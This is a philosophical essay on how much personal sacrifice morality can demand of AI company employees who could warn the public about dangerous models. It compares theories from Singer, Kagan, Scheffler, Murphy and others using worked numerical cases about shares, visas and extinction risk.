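The moderate principle is easier to accept, but in a later postscript Singer called it "too weak" because it makes the duty to help too easy to avoid. He had left readers to decide what is morally significant. The critic John Arthur replied that people could disagree about whether even fashionable clothes are morally significant without being obviously irrational. The veteran would keep $5 million, so his other $3 million would mostly buy luxuries. The newcomer's $2 million would buy a house and decades of security, which most people would call significant.

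If the moderate principle were the whole of our duty, she could therefore stay silent in the chatbot case. She could also stay silent in the extinction case, because once a loss counts as significant, the principle doesn't require it, whether one life is at stake or 8 billion. Singer meant the principle only as a minimum that nearly everyone would accept, and it is a poor guide to where duty ends.

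He also holds that a crowd of bystanders does not reduce anyone's duty, with one sensible exception. People who act after others have helped need to do only what is left. An employee whose colleague has just published the test results may owe the public only confirmation that they are genuine.

### Kagan's case against any limit

Nearly everyone agrees that we have some reason to promote other people's good. In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), Shelly Kagan argues that anyone who thinks there is a limit to what we must do for others therefore needs to justify it, and that nobody has.

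Kagan objects that the obvious explanation, the cost to the person who has to help, would justify too much, as Sobel recounts in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*. If avoiding a $2 million loss makes it permissible for the newcomer to let the chatbot injure a user, it is unclear why it would not also make it permissible for her to injure one herself. Hardly anybody thinks she may do that. So something besides the size of her loss must explain why she may stay silent, and people who appeal to cost have not said what it is.

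On Kagan's view, all three employees must speak in both cases and then keep looking for ways to do more good. His argument is weakest where it assumes that a limit on sacrifice needs a further justification and that we should drop the limit if we can't find one. Someone could answer that the permission to keep part of one's life for oneself is as basic as the duty to help, and that Kagan has no deeper justification for that duty either.

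Some philosophers defend unlimited moral demands by questioning the intuition that they are excessive. Braddock (2013), in *Defusing the demandingness objection*, argues that the causes of such intuitions make them unreliable. This gives an employee good reason to distrust her sense that $2 million is too much to ask, but it doesn't show that morality can demand unlimited sacrifice.

### Extra weight for one's own life

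Samuel Scheffler proposed the best-known compromise in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). He gives each person a prerogative, a moral permission to give her own interests more weight than those of strangers. In its simplest form, she may refuse to help when:

k × her own loss > the good she would do

Here k is a fixed number greater than 1. If k is 10, she may weigh each of her own losses ten times as heavily. She may also ignore the multiplier and help anyway, so acts of great generosity count as good but optional.

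With a multiplier of 10, the veteran's loss in the chatbot case counts as 4.7 points. He would prevent 10 points of harm, so he must speak. The newcomer's loss counts as 30.4 points and the visa holder's as 50.4, so both may stay silent. In the extinction case all three must speak, because 400,000 points of harm is far more than any of these losses.

Kagan objects that Scheffler's rule, which lets people multiply the weight of their own interests, permits causing harm as well as allowing it. Under the rule, a new employee could write the false safety statement her manager asked for if keeping her shares mattered enough to her after the multiplication. Scheffler's defenders can limit the permission to allowing harm, which seems right, but they then need a separate argument that causing harm is worse.

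Another difficulty is that k would have to be about 80,000 to release the visa holder from his duty in the extinction case. Mogensen points out in *Moral demands and the far future* that, on plausible assumptions, a person with a multiplier of k can refuse to run a risk of death greater than n/k, even to save n lives for certain. A multiplier of 80,000 would let the visa holder refuse to save eight people for certain if it meant a risk of dying greater than one in 10,000, roughly that of a year's driving in America, and very few people would accept that.

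### A fair share

Under Liam Murphy's fair-share principle, people have to sacrifice only as much as they would if everyone did their part. If everyone did, a warning would require almost no sacrifice from the three employees, so all three may keep quiet in both cases, even the veteran, however rich he is.

A cheaper rescue counts against Murphy's principle, as the case of the two drowning children does. Two people can save a stranger's life for $20 between them, and one refuses to pay his $10. Under the principle, the other has no duty to pay the full $20, but most people would say she should pay it and then be angry with him.

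Murphy's principle also doesn't cover all of an AI employee's loss. If the share price falls because a regulator halts a release, it would have fallen even if everyone had behaved perfectly, so the veteran can't use the principle to avoid that loss.

An employee also can't reduce what she owes by pointing to people who failed in the past. Murphy, as quoted by Mogensen, compares her position with the one she would be in if everyone complied "from that point on". Murphy reasons that another person's refusal is not like bad weather, because that person still has the duty to act. Mogensen observes that this reasoning doesn't apply to someone who can no longer act, such as a manager who ignored the danger and has since died.

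He adds that a fair-share limit hardly reduces what morality demands when the long-term future is at stake. If later generations can be trusted to avoid catastrophe, surviving the present danger is worth much more, because a long future is more likely to follow. Better behaviour by others would therefore make reducing the risk of extinction now more valuable, and so require more of each person.

### One large loss or an endless series

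The objection that Singer asks too much is most persuasive when applied to repeated giving. A person who saves one famine victim can save another the next day, and another the day after. Each gift is modest, but together they can leave her with almost nothing.

In *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004), Garrett Cullity argues that an unlimited duty to give undermines itself. We help people partly so that they can have homes, friendships and projects of their own. If it were wrong for anyone to spend money on these while others were in need, it would be odd to have a duty to provide them. So a person may keep what a life with such things requires, even though she could do more good by giving it up. The argument is vague about how much that is, and it was designed for a lifetime of giving. Cullity distinguishes such recurring costs from those a person bears only once.

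Warning the public usually involves one large loss. Once the newcomer has spoken and the company has fired her, she has no access to further test results and no shares left to lose. She can still make friends, work and build a home, so the argument from repeated demands does little to excuse her from speaking. By comparison, someone who gives away 10% of a $300,000 salary for thirty years gives $900,000, nearly half of what the newcomer would lose.

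Even a loss that an employee suffers only once can be too much to ask, just as it would be too much to ask for both her legs. Some single losses also hurt for years, as being uprooted would for the visa holder's daughter. And an employee can face the choice twice if she moves from one AI company to another, as Jacob Coxon did, though she can avoid that by working in a different industry.

In *Whistle-blowing and morality*, Bouville (2007) challenges the duty to warn by comparing it with charity. He tells readers to sell their houses and cars and send the money to people starving in Africa, which he says would save more lives than any whistleblower has. Nobody does this, so anyone who tells whistleblowers they must ruin themselves is holding them to a rule he doesn't follow himself.

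In the chatbot case, a duty to speak is hard to reconcile with what the veteran's money could do elsewhere. If a good charity can save a life for $5,000, his $3 million would save 600 people, while his warning would spare one person an injury. If he may keep the money when it could save 600 lives, it seems strange that he must lose it to prevent one injury. A strict consequentialist might even advise him to keep quiet and donate the $3 million, provided he would actually donate it.

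One reply is that breaking a rule doesn't show the rule is false, and Singer would agree that nearly everyone breaks this one. A better reply appeals to the special duty of rescue. Hurka describes someone who passes a drowning child while hurrying to make an urgent donation that will save two lives. Many people think she must stop, even though the donation would do more good. A duty to warn could outrank charity in the same way.

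Still, 50 unidentified users with a 2% chance of benefiting are very different from one child in a pond, so Bouville's challenge keeps some force in the chatbot case. It has much less force in the extinction case, because saving 8,000 people at $5,000 a life would cost $40 million, and the newcomer can do as much for $2 million.

### The person left unhelped

Sobel thinks the complaint that a morality demands too much rests on a hidden assumption, that the costs a morality requires matter more than the costs it allows. Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but somewhat reduced life with one. Sally will die unless he gives her the other. People say that a morality requiring Joe to give it would be too demanding. Sobel replies that Sally loses her life under a morality that lets Joe refuse, which is a bigger loss than his, yet nobody calls that morality too demanding on her.

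According to Sobel, people who object that consequentialism demands too much overlook the person who suffers when no one is required to help her. They overlook her because they already believe that a loss morality requires someone to bear matters more than a loss it merely allows. Consequentialists deny this, so the objection cannot prove them wrong. Sobel concludes that we should reject consequentialism for independent reasons or not at all.

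In the chatbot case, the newcomer is in Joe's position and the injured user is in Sally's. Hurka defends counting only the newcomer's sacrifice as a demand, because a demand falls only on the person who has the duty. But that doesn't explain why the user's injury should count for less than the newcomer's shares. The newcomer needs a reason for that, such as that her life is her own and she did not create the danger. The second claim is harder to make if she helped build the chatbot.

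Sobel's argument is weaker when the people at risk have not yet been born. Mogensen explains that any choice that changes the long-term future also changes who will exist in it. If we had chosen a better future, someone born into the worse one would usually never have existed. So unless her life is not worth living, she can't complain, as Sally can, that we should have helped her. But all 8 billion people in the extinction case are already alive and could make Sally's complaint.

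### A fixed cap or a rising threshold

The rules so far differ in where they set the limit and whether it is fixed. Under a fixed cap, nobody has to lose more than a set amount, however many people are in danger, while a rising threshold requires people to accept greater losses when they can prevent more harm.

A fixed cap guarantees that some part of each person's life remains her own. If the limit moves with the stakes, someone can always describe a bigger danger and demand more. Singer attributes a more practical argument to Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson. If ordinary people can't live up to a moral code, they may give up on it altogether, so it is better to ask for a smaller sacrifice that they will make.

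That practical argument works better for paying taxes or keeping promises than for warnings, because one person speaking up may be enough. Suppose five employees know of a danger and each has a 30% chance of obeying a very demanding rule to speak up. The chance that at least one of them does is 83%. If a less demanding rule allowed silence, all five might obey it without anyone warning the public.

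The argument for a rising threshold keeps the newcomer's loss the same and increases the harm she could prevent. Most people would let her stay silent and keep $2 million if speaking would spare one person an injury. If it would save a hundred lives, many would hesitate. If it would certainly save everyone on Earth, almost nobody would let her refuse. A fixed cap on required sacrifice would give the same answer in all three cases, because her loss is the same.

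Scheffler's multiplier gives a threshold that rises in proportion to the harm prevented, so preventing ten times the harm can require ten times the loss. A threshold could also rise more slowly. Suppose the largest loss a person must accept, in points, is the base-10 logarithm of the harm prevented. Each tenfold increase in harm then raises the limit by one point. The limit is 1 point in the chatbot case and 5.6 points in the extinction case. This formula is invented to illustrate a slower rise, and its exact figures don't matter.

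| Rule | Who must speak in the chatbot case | Who must speak in the extinction case |
|---|---|---|
| Singer's strong principle | All three | All three |
| Kagan's rejection of limits | All three | All three |
| Singer's moderate principle, taken as the whole duty | Veteran | Veteran |
| Scheffler's prerogative, with a multiplier of 10 | Veteran | All three |
| Murphy's fair share | Nobody | Nobody |
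| Fixed cap of 2 points | Veteran | Veteran |
| Fixed cap of 4 points | Veteran, newcomer | Veteran, newcomer |
| Threshold that rises slowly | Veteran | All three |

The table leaves out Cullity, whose limit applies to a lifetime of giving, and Sobel, who criticises an argument but proposes no rule.

Only Murphy's principle permits the veteran to stay silent, so his silence is the hardest to defend. A cap of 2 points lets the newcomer stay silent while 8,000 expected lives are lost. With a cap of 4 she must speak, but she must also give up nearly everything she expected to own to spare one person an injury. Scheffler's multiplier and the slowly rising threshold give the answers most people would want in both cases, which no single cap does.

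Halving or doubling the weights for injury and death changes only one verdict. At half weight, the visa holder's loss is slightly greater than the injury he would prevent, so even Singer and Kagan would let him stay silent in the chatbot case. Future earnings matter more. If the newcomer can count on another $3 million in pay, her loss falls from 3.04 to 0.50, and Scheffler's prerogative, both caps and the slowly rising threshold all require her to speak in the chatbot case. Her duty to warn the public therefore depends heavily on whether anyone will hire her afterwards.

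The loss Daniel Kokotajlo risked scored 1.90 on the same scale. Under the slowly rising threshold, he would have had a duty to refuse OpenAI's exit agreement only if his freedom to speak would prevent at least 80 points of harm, or between one and two deaths. He did not yet know what he would want to say, which helps explain why people called his refusal admirable without thinking he had to refuse.

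### Tiny chances of enormous harm

In the extinction case, the duty to give up $2 million depends entirely on a one-in-a-million chance, which many people find absurd. The reasoning also seems open to abuse, because anyone could create a duty by imagining a large enough catastrophe.

The problem gets much worse if people who don't exist yet count too. Mogensen uses a cautious estimate by Nick Bostrom that about 10 million billion people could live in the future if the Earth stays habitable for a billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save 10 billion lives on average, instead of 8,000. Scheffler's multiplier would have to be about 100 billion to release the visa holder. With a multiplier that large, the visa holder could refuse to save everyone alive today if saving them carried a one-in-ten risk of his own death.

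Such demands can also arise outside emergencies. Some philosophers defend consequentialism by saying it requires so much only because the world is in a terrible state. Mogensen answers with a simple economic model in which nobody is poor and each generation decides how much to save for later ones. If savings earn 4% a year and the yearly chance of extinction is 0.1%, people who count future generations equally should save about 97.5% of what they produce. This demand comes from ordinary growth, though the model is crude and some economists say more realistic assumptions would cut the figure substantially.

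A slowly rising threshold works better with large numbers. Counting future people multiplies the stakes in the extinction case by more than a million, but it only raises the limit from 5.6 points to 11.7. But a person's own death counts as 50 points, so she would never have to accept certain death to save everyone alive, only a risk of about 23%. Many people would think she ought to accept certain death. Every way of limiting what very large stakes can demand seems to lead to some conclusion that is hard to believe.

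Small chances add up across many people, which is a problem for one response, ignoring any chance below a cutoff such as one in 100,000. If a million people each ignored an independent one-in-a-million chance to prevent a catastrophe, together they would give up a 63% chance of preventing it. People also take small risks seriously when many others share them. If each of the world's 8 billion people would pay one cent to make their own death one in a million less likely, they would raise $80 million, 40 times the value of the newcomer's shares.

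A better answer to the worry about imagined catastrophes is to ask where the probability comes from. An employee who has seen a model escape its safeguards in a test has some basis for saying that her warning could matter. One who only has a bad feeling might say the chance is one in a million when it is really one in a trillion. At one in a trillion, a warning that could save 8 billion lives would save less than a hundredth of a life on average, and even the veteran would have no duty to speak. A false alarm could also do harm, for instance by making people ignore the next warning, so a warning with a very small estimated benefit might really do slightly more harm than good.

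It seems reasonable to require more evidence as the claimed catastrophe grows. In the extinction case, the newcomer has a duty to speak only if she has seen evidence for the one-in-a-million figure. If she has, the low probability is a much weaker excuse for silence than it first appears, because everyone on Earth would share the benefit.

### Can a duty be heroic?

If morality requires the newcomer to give up $2 million, it may seem wrong to praise her for doing it. Bouville argues that whistleblowing cannot be both required and heroic, because "one cannot be a hero just by doing one's duty". He suspects that people who want more whistleblowing call whistleblowers heroes to inspire them and call whistleblowing a duty to pressure them, without noticing that the two claims conflict. He also mocks an engineering ethics textbook that treats whistleblowing as an obligation but says it may go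 beyond duty if the consequences are too harsh.

He is right that the same act can't be both required and optional for the same person at the same time. But the textbook's claim makes sense if the duty applies only up to a certain level of sacrifice.

An act can be both a duty and heroic, because heroism depends on how hard the act is. A father who runs into a burning house to save his son is doing his duty, and his neighbours are right to call him a hero. In the extinction case, with good evidence, the newcomer has a duty to warn, and she loses nearly everything she expected to own by doing it. She deserves praise because most people in her place would find that extremely hard. In the chatbot case she loses as much but has no duty to warn, so she also deserves credit for doing more than she had to. The veteran has a duty to warn in both cases, but his act is less heroic because he stays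 rich.

Whistleblowing can also harm people's mental health and families. Bouville reports that Rothschild and Miethe found severe depression or anxiety in 84% of the whistleblowers they studied, and family problems in over half of those they interviewed. Like the study's figures on dismissal, these are biased towards people who suffered, but the veteran can't assume that his $5 million will protect him from such harm.

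Bouville also thinks that an employee who says "I have a duty to my family not to sacrifice my career" usually means that he doesn't want to sacrifice it. That is a fair criticism of the veteran if he says that his children need $8 million when they would have $5 million anyway. It is unfair to the visa holder, because his daughter would lose her home and school whatever reasons he gave.

Professionals are often taught the more lenient view. In *Supererogation in Social Work*, Bibus (2015) writes that he used to teach students they had no duty to risk their livelihoods, but later came to doubt it. He discusses Germaine Clarno, a social worker who in 2014 helped expose secret lists that hid how long patients waited for care at American veterans' hospitals. She went public after staff who had complained internally faced harassment and retaliation.

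Bibus draws on the philosopher Andrew Flescher, who thinks people have a duty to keep improving morally, so an act that was once optional for someone can later become her duty. This would explain why brave people so often feel they had no choice. But it also implies, strangely, that someone who never tries to become better owes less than someone who does.

Flescher also says that others may demand that we do our duty. So if speaking out threatened Clarno with a greater sacrifice than morality can require, she might have blamed herself for staying silent, but nobody else could fairly have blamed her.

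## Whether high pay and a part in building the systems raise what is owed

In Peter Singer's example, a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a pond did nothing to create the danger. An AI employee who learns that a chatbot will injure people may have helped to train it, and she probably owns shares that gain value when it sells. Theories about helping strangers don't account for either fact, so they may understate what she owes.

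### Harm one helps to cause

Most people think you must sometimes sacrifice more to avoid causing a harm than to prevent the same harm. In *Doing and allowing harm*, Woollard imagines a boulder rushing towards Bob. You may refuse to stop it with your car if that would kill you, but you may not push a boulder towards Bob to save your own life.

Woollard defends this difference by appealing to ownership, as Blair (2015) explains in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*. Your body and belongings would hardly be yours if others could damage them whenever that did some good, or if you had to hand them over whenever someone needed them more. So morality has to forbid other people to harm you and let you refuse some requests for help. Woollard still thinks that bystanders who are personally involved in a rare emergency must make substantial sacrifices. Blair's example is someone who breaks an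 arm while saving a drowning child.

In *Responding to Global Poverty*, a book about what rich people owe the world's poor, Barry and Øverland place enabling harm between doing harm and allowing it. Someone enables harm when, for example, he supplies the means for others to do it. They argue that people owe strangers only a moderate sacrifice, even when the stranger is in front of them and nobody else can help, but that those who enable harm owe more and those who do harm generally owe more still. *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* (Barry, 2019), a reply to critics of the book, gives the example of a country that sells arms to a dictator who uses them to terrorise his own people. A company that releases a model it knows can plan attacks on a power grid is in a similar position.

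This could make a large difference in the chatbot case, where Samuel Scheffler's prerogative excused the newcomer because a multiplier of 10 raised her loss to 30.4 points, against the 10 points of harm she would prevent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a stronger duty shrinks such a permission. If you may prefer one unit of your own good to ten units of a stranger's, and your duty to your child is five times as strong, you may prefer that unit to only two units of the child's.

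The same division applies to employees who helped build the system. If helping to build the chatbot makes the newcomer's duty five times as strong, her loss counts as only 6.1 points and she has to speak. The visa holder's loss counts as 10.1 points, which is just enough to excuse him. Nobody knows the right multiplier, but anything above about three would require the newcomer to speak.

An employee's part in building the system also answers Bouville's question of why whistleblowers should ruin themselves when nobody sells a house to feed the starving. Barry and Øverland note that someone who severely harms an innocent person ordinarily has to do more for that victim than for equally needy people she hasn't harmed. A driver who hits a cyclist can't justify leaving him in the road by saying that the cost of taking him to hospital would do more good in a famine. The veteran's $3 million could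 save 600 lives through a charity, but if he helped to build the chatbot, its users have a claim on him that those 600 people don't.

### Whistleblowing as a way out of complicity

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Davis bases his theory of whistleblowing on the whistleblower's own part in the wrong. The usual theory, from the business ethicist Richard De George, treats whistleblowers as people who prevent harm to others at a reasonable risk to themselves. Davis thinks the facts contradict it, because whistleblowers often suffer badly and many prevent nothing. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, testified about their faulty seals in 1986, after the Challenger disaster killed seven astronauts. His testimony could not save them, but if he had kept quiet, he would have helped to mislead the investigators.

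Kenyon, in *Repercussions and responsibility*, paraphrases Davis's conditions. A person must blow the whistle when:

1. she knows of the problem because of her involvement in the organisation;
2. she belongs to it voluntarily;
3. she believes that what it is doing is morally wrong;
4. she believes that her involvement contributes to the problem, which will probably continue unless she reports it.

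She must also have good grounds for believing that the organisation is doing wrong and that she is contributing to it, and both beliefs must be true. Requiring them to be true is awkward for AI employees, who may not find out for years whether a system was as dangerous as it looked.

De George's conditions, in Kenyon's paraphrase, require someone to speak only if the risk to her own wellbeing is reasonable. Davis's conditions include no such limit. Read literally, they would require the visa holder in the chatbot case to speak whatever happened to his family, and a junior engineer who wrote a hundred lines of the code to give up as much as the person who designed it. It seems more plausible that taking part in a wrong increases how much someone must sacrifice, but that a limit remains.

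The theory may also demand too little. If the wrong lies in taking part, an employee could end it by resigning silently, and the public would learn nothing. Resigning would stop her from adding to the harm, but it would do nothing about her past contribution, and the chatbot she trained would go on injuring people.

The possibility of a quiet resignation also changes how much an employee loses by warning the public. If the newcomer can't honestly go on working for the company, she loses her $2 million whether or not she speaks, so the only added loss from speaking is any harm to her later career. On the invented odds used earlier, a visa holder has a 30% chance of finding no new sponsor in time if he leaves quietly and a 40% chance if he leaves after a public quarrel. Speaking therefore adds 10 percentage points to the risk that his family has to leave the country, or half a point on the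 scale of losses, where leaving counts as 5.

Jacob Coxon was in roughly this position once he decided he could not keep building systems he thought might kill people. The argument doesn't apply to someone who can move to harmless work inside the company, or whose presence makes the product safer.

### One engineer among thousands

An engineer at a company with 5,300 employees may say that her share of any harm is tiny and that the chatbot would have been released without her. Barry answers with the example of ten people who push a boulder off a hill and crush those below, when any five of them could have done it. Each contributes to the deaths even though none of them makes a difference. In another of his examples, ten people each dump waste in a river and poison Sally downstream. If one of them said that Sally would have died anyway, Barry thinks we would rightly scoff.

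In their book, Barry and Øverland accept that people who know they make no difference to a harm owe less than people who do make a difference, but still significantly more than people who had no part in it. Barry's own account helps explain why they owe less. He says that someone gives rise to a cost when removing that person from the scene would spare the victim. If any one of the ten pushers were removed, the boulder would still fall.

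Dividing the harm equally among the people who caused it gives a rough idea of each person's share. If 100 people built the chatbot, each one's share of its 50 serious injuries is half an injury, which is not tiny. Divided among all 5,300 employees, the share is less than a hundredth of an injury each. Recruiters and accountants helped make the chatbot possible, but calling them its builders is a stretch, so the tiny-share defence works well for them here. The defence fails when the possible harm is vast. If a system had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected toll would be 8 million deaths, or about 1,500 per employee.

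Another objection draws on Montero (2008), *Global deprivation—whose duties?*, which argues that causing a bad situation gives someone a special responsibility for it only if she broke a duty in causing it. The newcomer joined in good faith and did her work competently, so on this view she owes the chatbot's users no more than any bystander does.

That seems too lenient. In 1978 the structural engineer William LeMessurier discovered that the Citicorp Center, a Manhattan skyscraper whose frame he had designed, could collapse in a severe storm. Though he feared for his career, he told the owner, and welders strengthened the joints. Even if his error had been innocent, most people would say he owed the occupants more than another engineer who happened to notice it. Montero's objection is strongest for an employee who left before anyone ran the alarming test. It doesn't apply to someone who sees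 the result and keeps working on the product, because she then knows what she is helping to release.

The newcomer often will not know whether her own work is to blame, since a model's dangerous abilities can rarely be traced to one person's code. Barry (2005), in *Applying the contribution principle*, argues that people who merely suspect that they may have substantially contributed to severe deprivation should make efforts to address it. Suspicion is reason enough to look at the test records or write to a manager, but it is a weak reason to give up $2 million. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that her work contributed, and that her duty would be five times as strong if it did. On average, her duty is 2.2 times as strong, less than the roughly three times that would require her to speak in the chatbot case. She should still look into whether her work contributed, because doing so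 may require very little of her.

### People who joined to reduce the danger

Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who strongly objects to chemical and biological weapons. An older chemist urges him to take a job at a laboratory that develops them, because otherwise the job will go to someone who would pursue the work with more zeal. Williams thought it absurd to say that George had to accept. Some safety researchers give the older chemist's argument as their reason for working at an AI company.

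Suppose George takes the job and slows the work down. The people the weapons later kill would not have been safe without him, because the weapons would have arrived sooner. The same is true of a safety researcher who has actually made a model less dangerous. As a contributor, she owes its victims less than a colleague who only made it more powerful.

If an employee's excuse for joining a lab is that a more zealous candidate would otherwise have taken the job, she is obliged to act differently from that candidate. If George sees the laboratory hide a deadly leak and says nothing in order to keep his post, he has done what the more zealous candidate would have done. His presence made things better only if he acts differently when it matters. He can reply that he will do more good by staying, and sometimes he will be right, but a person who gives that reply at every alarming discovery has done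 little to restrain the laboratory.

### What the job commits people to

Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola argue in *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2019) that members of an organisation have a duty to report its abuses. They think an organisation works as it should only if its members answer to one another for how they use the powers of their roles. This duty doesn't depend on having caused any harm, so it covers a tester who never trained the model. The argument fits Bullock and Arnold's example, in which a company's managers used their positions to misreport a test, but it fits Coxon's case badly because he accused nobody at Anthropic of abusing a position.

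*Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* (2024) criticizes a related account by Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti for not distinguishing degrees of involvement within a hierarchy. The same problem arises at an AI company. The vice president who approved the release and an engineer whom nobody consulted are both members of the company, but it would be odd if they owed the public an equal sacrifice. The article also argues that whistleblowing should be a last resort, not a routine way of holding colleagues to account.

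Some jobs oblige people to take large risks. Firefighters go into burning buildings, and the American Medical Association's code of ethics tells doctors to give urgent care in disasters even at greater than usual risk to themselves. People know about the danger before they take these jobs, their employers train and equip them to reduce it, and the public relies on them to turn up. Even so, nobody expects a firefighter to enter a building that is about to collapse.

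Most AI employees accepted nothing like this. Their companies did not ask them to promise to warn the public at their own expense, and some asked for the reverse, as OpenAI did in its old exit agreement and Google DeepMind did with its lifelong ban on criticism. The nearest thing to a professional promise is the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. It says that members have an additional obligation to report signs of risks in computer systems, and that whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders don't act. But programmers don't need to join the society to work, and they have no licence to lose.

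Safety staff differ from other employees because they agreed to find out whether the company's models are dangerous, and that work makes sense only if someone hears the results. California's SB 53 already singles them out for protection.

Woollard's account supports the same conclusion in another way. In one of her examples, as Blair describes it, an actor fails to turn up for a performance. His absence is only an omission, but it counts as harming the disappointed audience, because everyone presumes that actors will appear. By the same reasoning, a safety tester who keeps quiet about a failed test might be harming the users who presume that someone has checked, not merely letting them come to harm.

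Blair doubts that presumptions should matter this much. In another of the book's cases, a woman who is tired of car thieves removes her own car's brake cable, and a thief crashes and dies. Intuitively, she has harmed him. But if removing brake cables had become common in the neighbourhood, Woollard's account would seem to imply that she had only allowed his death, because a missing cable would no longer surprise anyone. By the same reasoning, AI safety testers who keep quiet would harm nobody as long as everyone in their industry expects them to keep quiet. A bad habit can't release them from their duty, which is better grounded in what they agreed to do when they took the job.

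Her role also limits the duty. She agreed to report her findings to people who could act on them, which usually means managers. If they bury a finding, she can be expected to take it to the board or a regulator, even at more risk than a colleague in marketing would have to take. But she did not agree to give up $2 million to tell a newspaper, so her role adds much less to any duty to warn the public.

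### What the salary pays for

Employers often have to pay more for dangerous work. If part of an AI researcher's salary were extra pay for moral danger, a researcher who took it and then kept quiet would be like a firefighter who takes a wage but won't enter a burning building.

High pay at AI companies doesn't look like a premium for accepting a duty to warn the public. The companies bid against each other for scarce people, and their shares soared because investors expected profits. An engineer who designs Anthropic's billing pages also gets shares, though few jobs there carry less moral danger. A company that pays for an engineer's work has not bought the public a promise that she will speak against it. Most American firefighters are volunteers who owe the same courage at a fire as paid ones, so even in that job the duty comes from having taken it on and not from the wage.

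Profiting from harm is a better reason to demand more. Barry and Øverland list it as a separate ground of responsibility and expect it to significantly increase what the rich owe the poor, though their book doesn't develop the argument. In a familiar example, someone who inherits a stolen painting has to give it back, even if she didn't know her grandfather stole it.

Suppose a company skips a safety test and releases its model early, and its share price rises 10%. About $730,000 of the veteran's $8 million then comes from the skipped test. If his warning leads a regulator to halt the release and the gain disappears, he can't count that $730,000 as a sacrifice, because he wasn't entitled to keep it.

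The argument from profit excludes one of his losses but not the largest, which is the unvested shares the company takes away when it dismisses him. Most of their value comes from work that would have been worth paying for even at a company that ran all its tests.

Profiting from a dangerous product affects what a person may count as a loss, but it does not by itself create a duty to warn. Almost everybody arguably profits from some harm or other. Since Anthropic listed, a retired teacher's pension fund may own its shares. Like the employees, she couldn't complain if the price fell, but she has seen no test results and has no warning to give.

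### Money the newcomer never had

If losses are measured only from what a person has now, a newcomer who speaks out loses her job but none of her wealth.

Some cases suggest that giving up money one never had is not a loss. A building inspector who turns down a $2 million bribe has as much money as before, and few people would think that missing out on the bribe could excuse him for passing an unsafe building. Other cases suggest the opposite. A bus driver who is dismissed a month before his pension vests has lost something, even though he never held it, because he worked for it and planned his old age around it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a moral view as demanding if it requires people either to make large sacrifices or to forgo large benefits, but this leaves open whether forgoing a benefit matters as much as an equal sacrifice.

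The newcomer's grant is only partly like the pension. It vests evenly over four years, at $500,000 a year, and she has worked for four months, two short of her first instalment. About $167,000 of the grant is therefore pay for work she has already done. The other $1.83 million would pay for work she hasn't started, and if the company dismisses her, she can work those years for another employer, for pay.

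She may also have accepted less cash in return for the shares, which would make the $167,000 look even less like a windfall. If she turned down a job that paid $600,000 a year in cash for one with a $300,000 salary plus equity, she has already given up $100,000 in wages.

The table shows how the choice of baseline affects her duty in the chatbot case, using Scheffler's multiplier of 10 and no extra weight for helping build the product. She has to speak if her weighted loss is below 10 points.

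| What counts as hers | Loss | Weighted loss | Must she speak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only her savings | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Savings and shares for work already done | 0.98 | 9.8 | Yes, narrowly |
| Savings and the whole grant, if a new employer would grant her $1 million | 0.65 | 6.5 | Yes |
| Savings and the whole grant, if no new employer would grant her anything | 3.04 | 30.4 | No |

The dispute about the baseline therefore matters most for employees who would struggle to find comparable work. A researcher whom three rival companies want to hire would lose too little to excuse silence, even on the most generous baseline.

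Expectations deserve some weight when a person has worked for the money or arranged her life around it, but little or none when the money depends on doing wrong. A couple who have leased a bigger flat because of the grant will suffer if they lose it. The newcomer's grant isn't a bribe, because the company promised it before she knew of any danger. But if she stays for the money and helps hide the test results, the shares she earns in those months are hard to tell apart from the inspector's bribe.

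The baseline also determines whether a company is making a threat or an offer. OpenAI's old exit agreement threatened shares that Daniel Kokotajlo had already earned, so by any account he risked a loss when he refused to sign. A company that offers departing staff extra severance in return for silence takes nothing from those who refuse. An employee who signs for the extra money has a far weaker excuse than one who signs to keep her savings. Coxon's case is mixed because he had worked four of the six months required for his first shares to vest. Most of that first instalment was pay for work he had done, while later instalments would have been pay for work he chose not to do.

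### Having plenty already

Because the veteran has $5 million in vested shares, his loss is small on the log-wealth scale, and his past may also increase what he owes. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone who has repeatedly and wrongly refused to help others, even when the benefit to them was far more than ten times his sacrifice. If he can next help at nine times his sacrifice, he would normally be free to refuse, but his record may mean that he has to help. People who "give back" after a career spent mostly on themselves may be responding to a similar obligation.

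Barry and Øverland similarly argue that people who keep failing to help when they should can be required to bear much greater costs. If the veteran watched two earlier tests go badly and never sent the board a confidential note, he has a weak case for saying that a public warning would now be too great a sacrifice. The newcomer has had only four months in which to act. But on the Encyclopedia's account, no one is obliged to die for two strangers, however long their record of selfishness.

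Kenyon proposes that the duty to blow the whistle should rise with a person's privilege, at work and in society, because retaliation tends to fall hardest on people who are already vulnerable. She criticizes De George and Davis for not allowing for this. De George, for instance, expects employees to report internally before they go outside, which may be safe for someone with long service and high standing but dangerous for someone without them. Kenyon's scale gives a veteran employee a stronger duty than a newcomer, which seems right. But social position is only a rough guide. A visa holder might be a highly paid man with a degree from a famous university and still have to leave the country, so it is better to look directly at what each person would lose.

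### Do large sums weaken the duty?

Someone could object that the veteran has more reason to stay silent, because $3 million is a lot to lose. On this view, a larger loss is a larger burden, and we should be slower to say that someone is morally required to bear it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a version of this idea in which the extra weight a person may give to her own good grows with the size of her loss. She might have to put up with a headache when the benefit to others is five times as great as her loss, but give up her legs only when it is twenty or thirty times as great. There may be some losses, such as being tortured to death, that morality can never require, however many lives they would save.

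Giving large losses extra weight protects the newcomer but does almost nothing for the veteran, if a loss is measured by how much worse it makes a person's life. That is a better measure than dollars. The veteran loses more dollars than the newcomer, which would give him the better excuse, but a founder with $1 billion who stood to lose $50 million would then have the best excuse in the company, which is hard to believe. Measured by its effect on his life, the veteran's loss is closer to the headache than to the legs. If his multiplier is 5 and the newcomer's is 30, his loss counts as 2.4 points and hers as 91.

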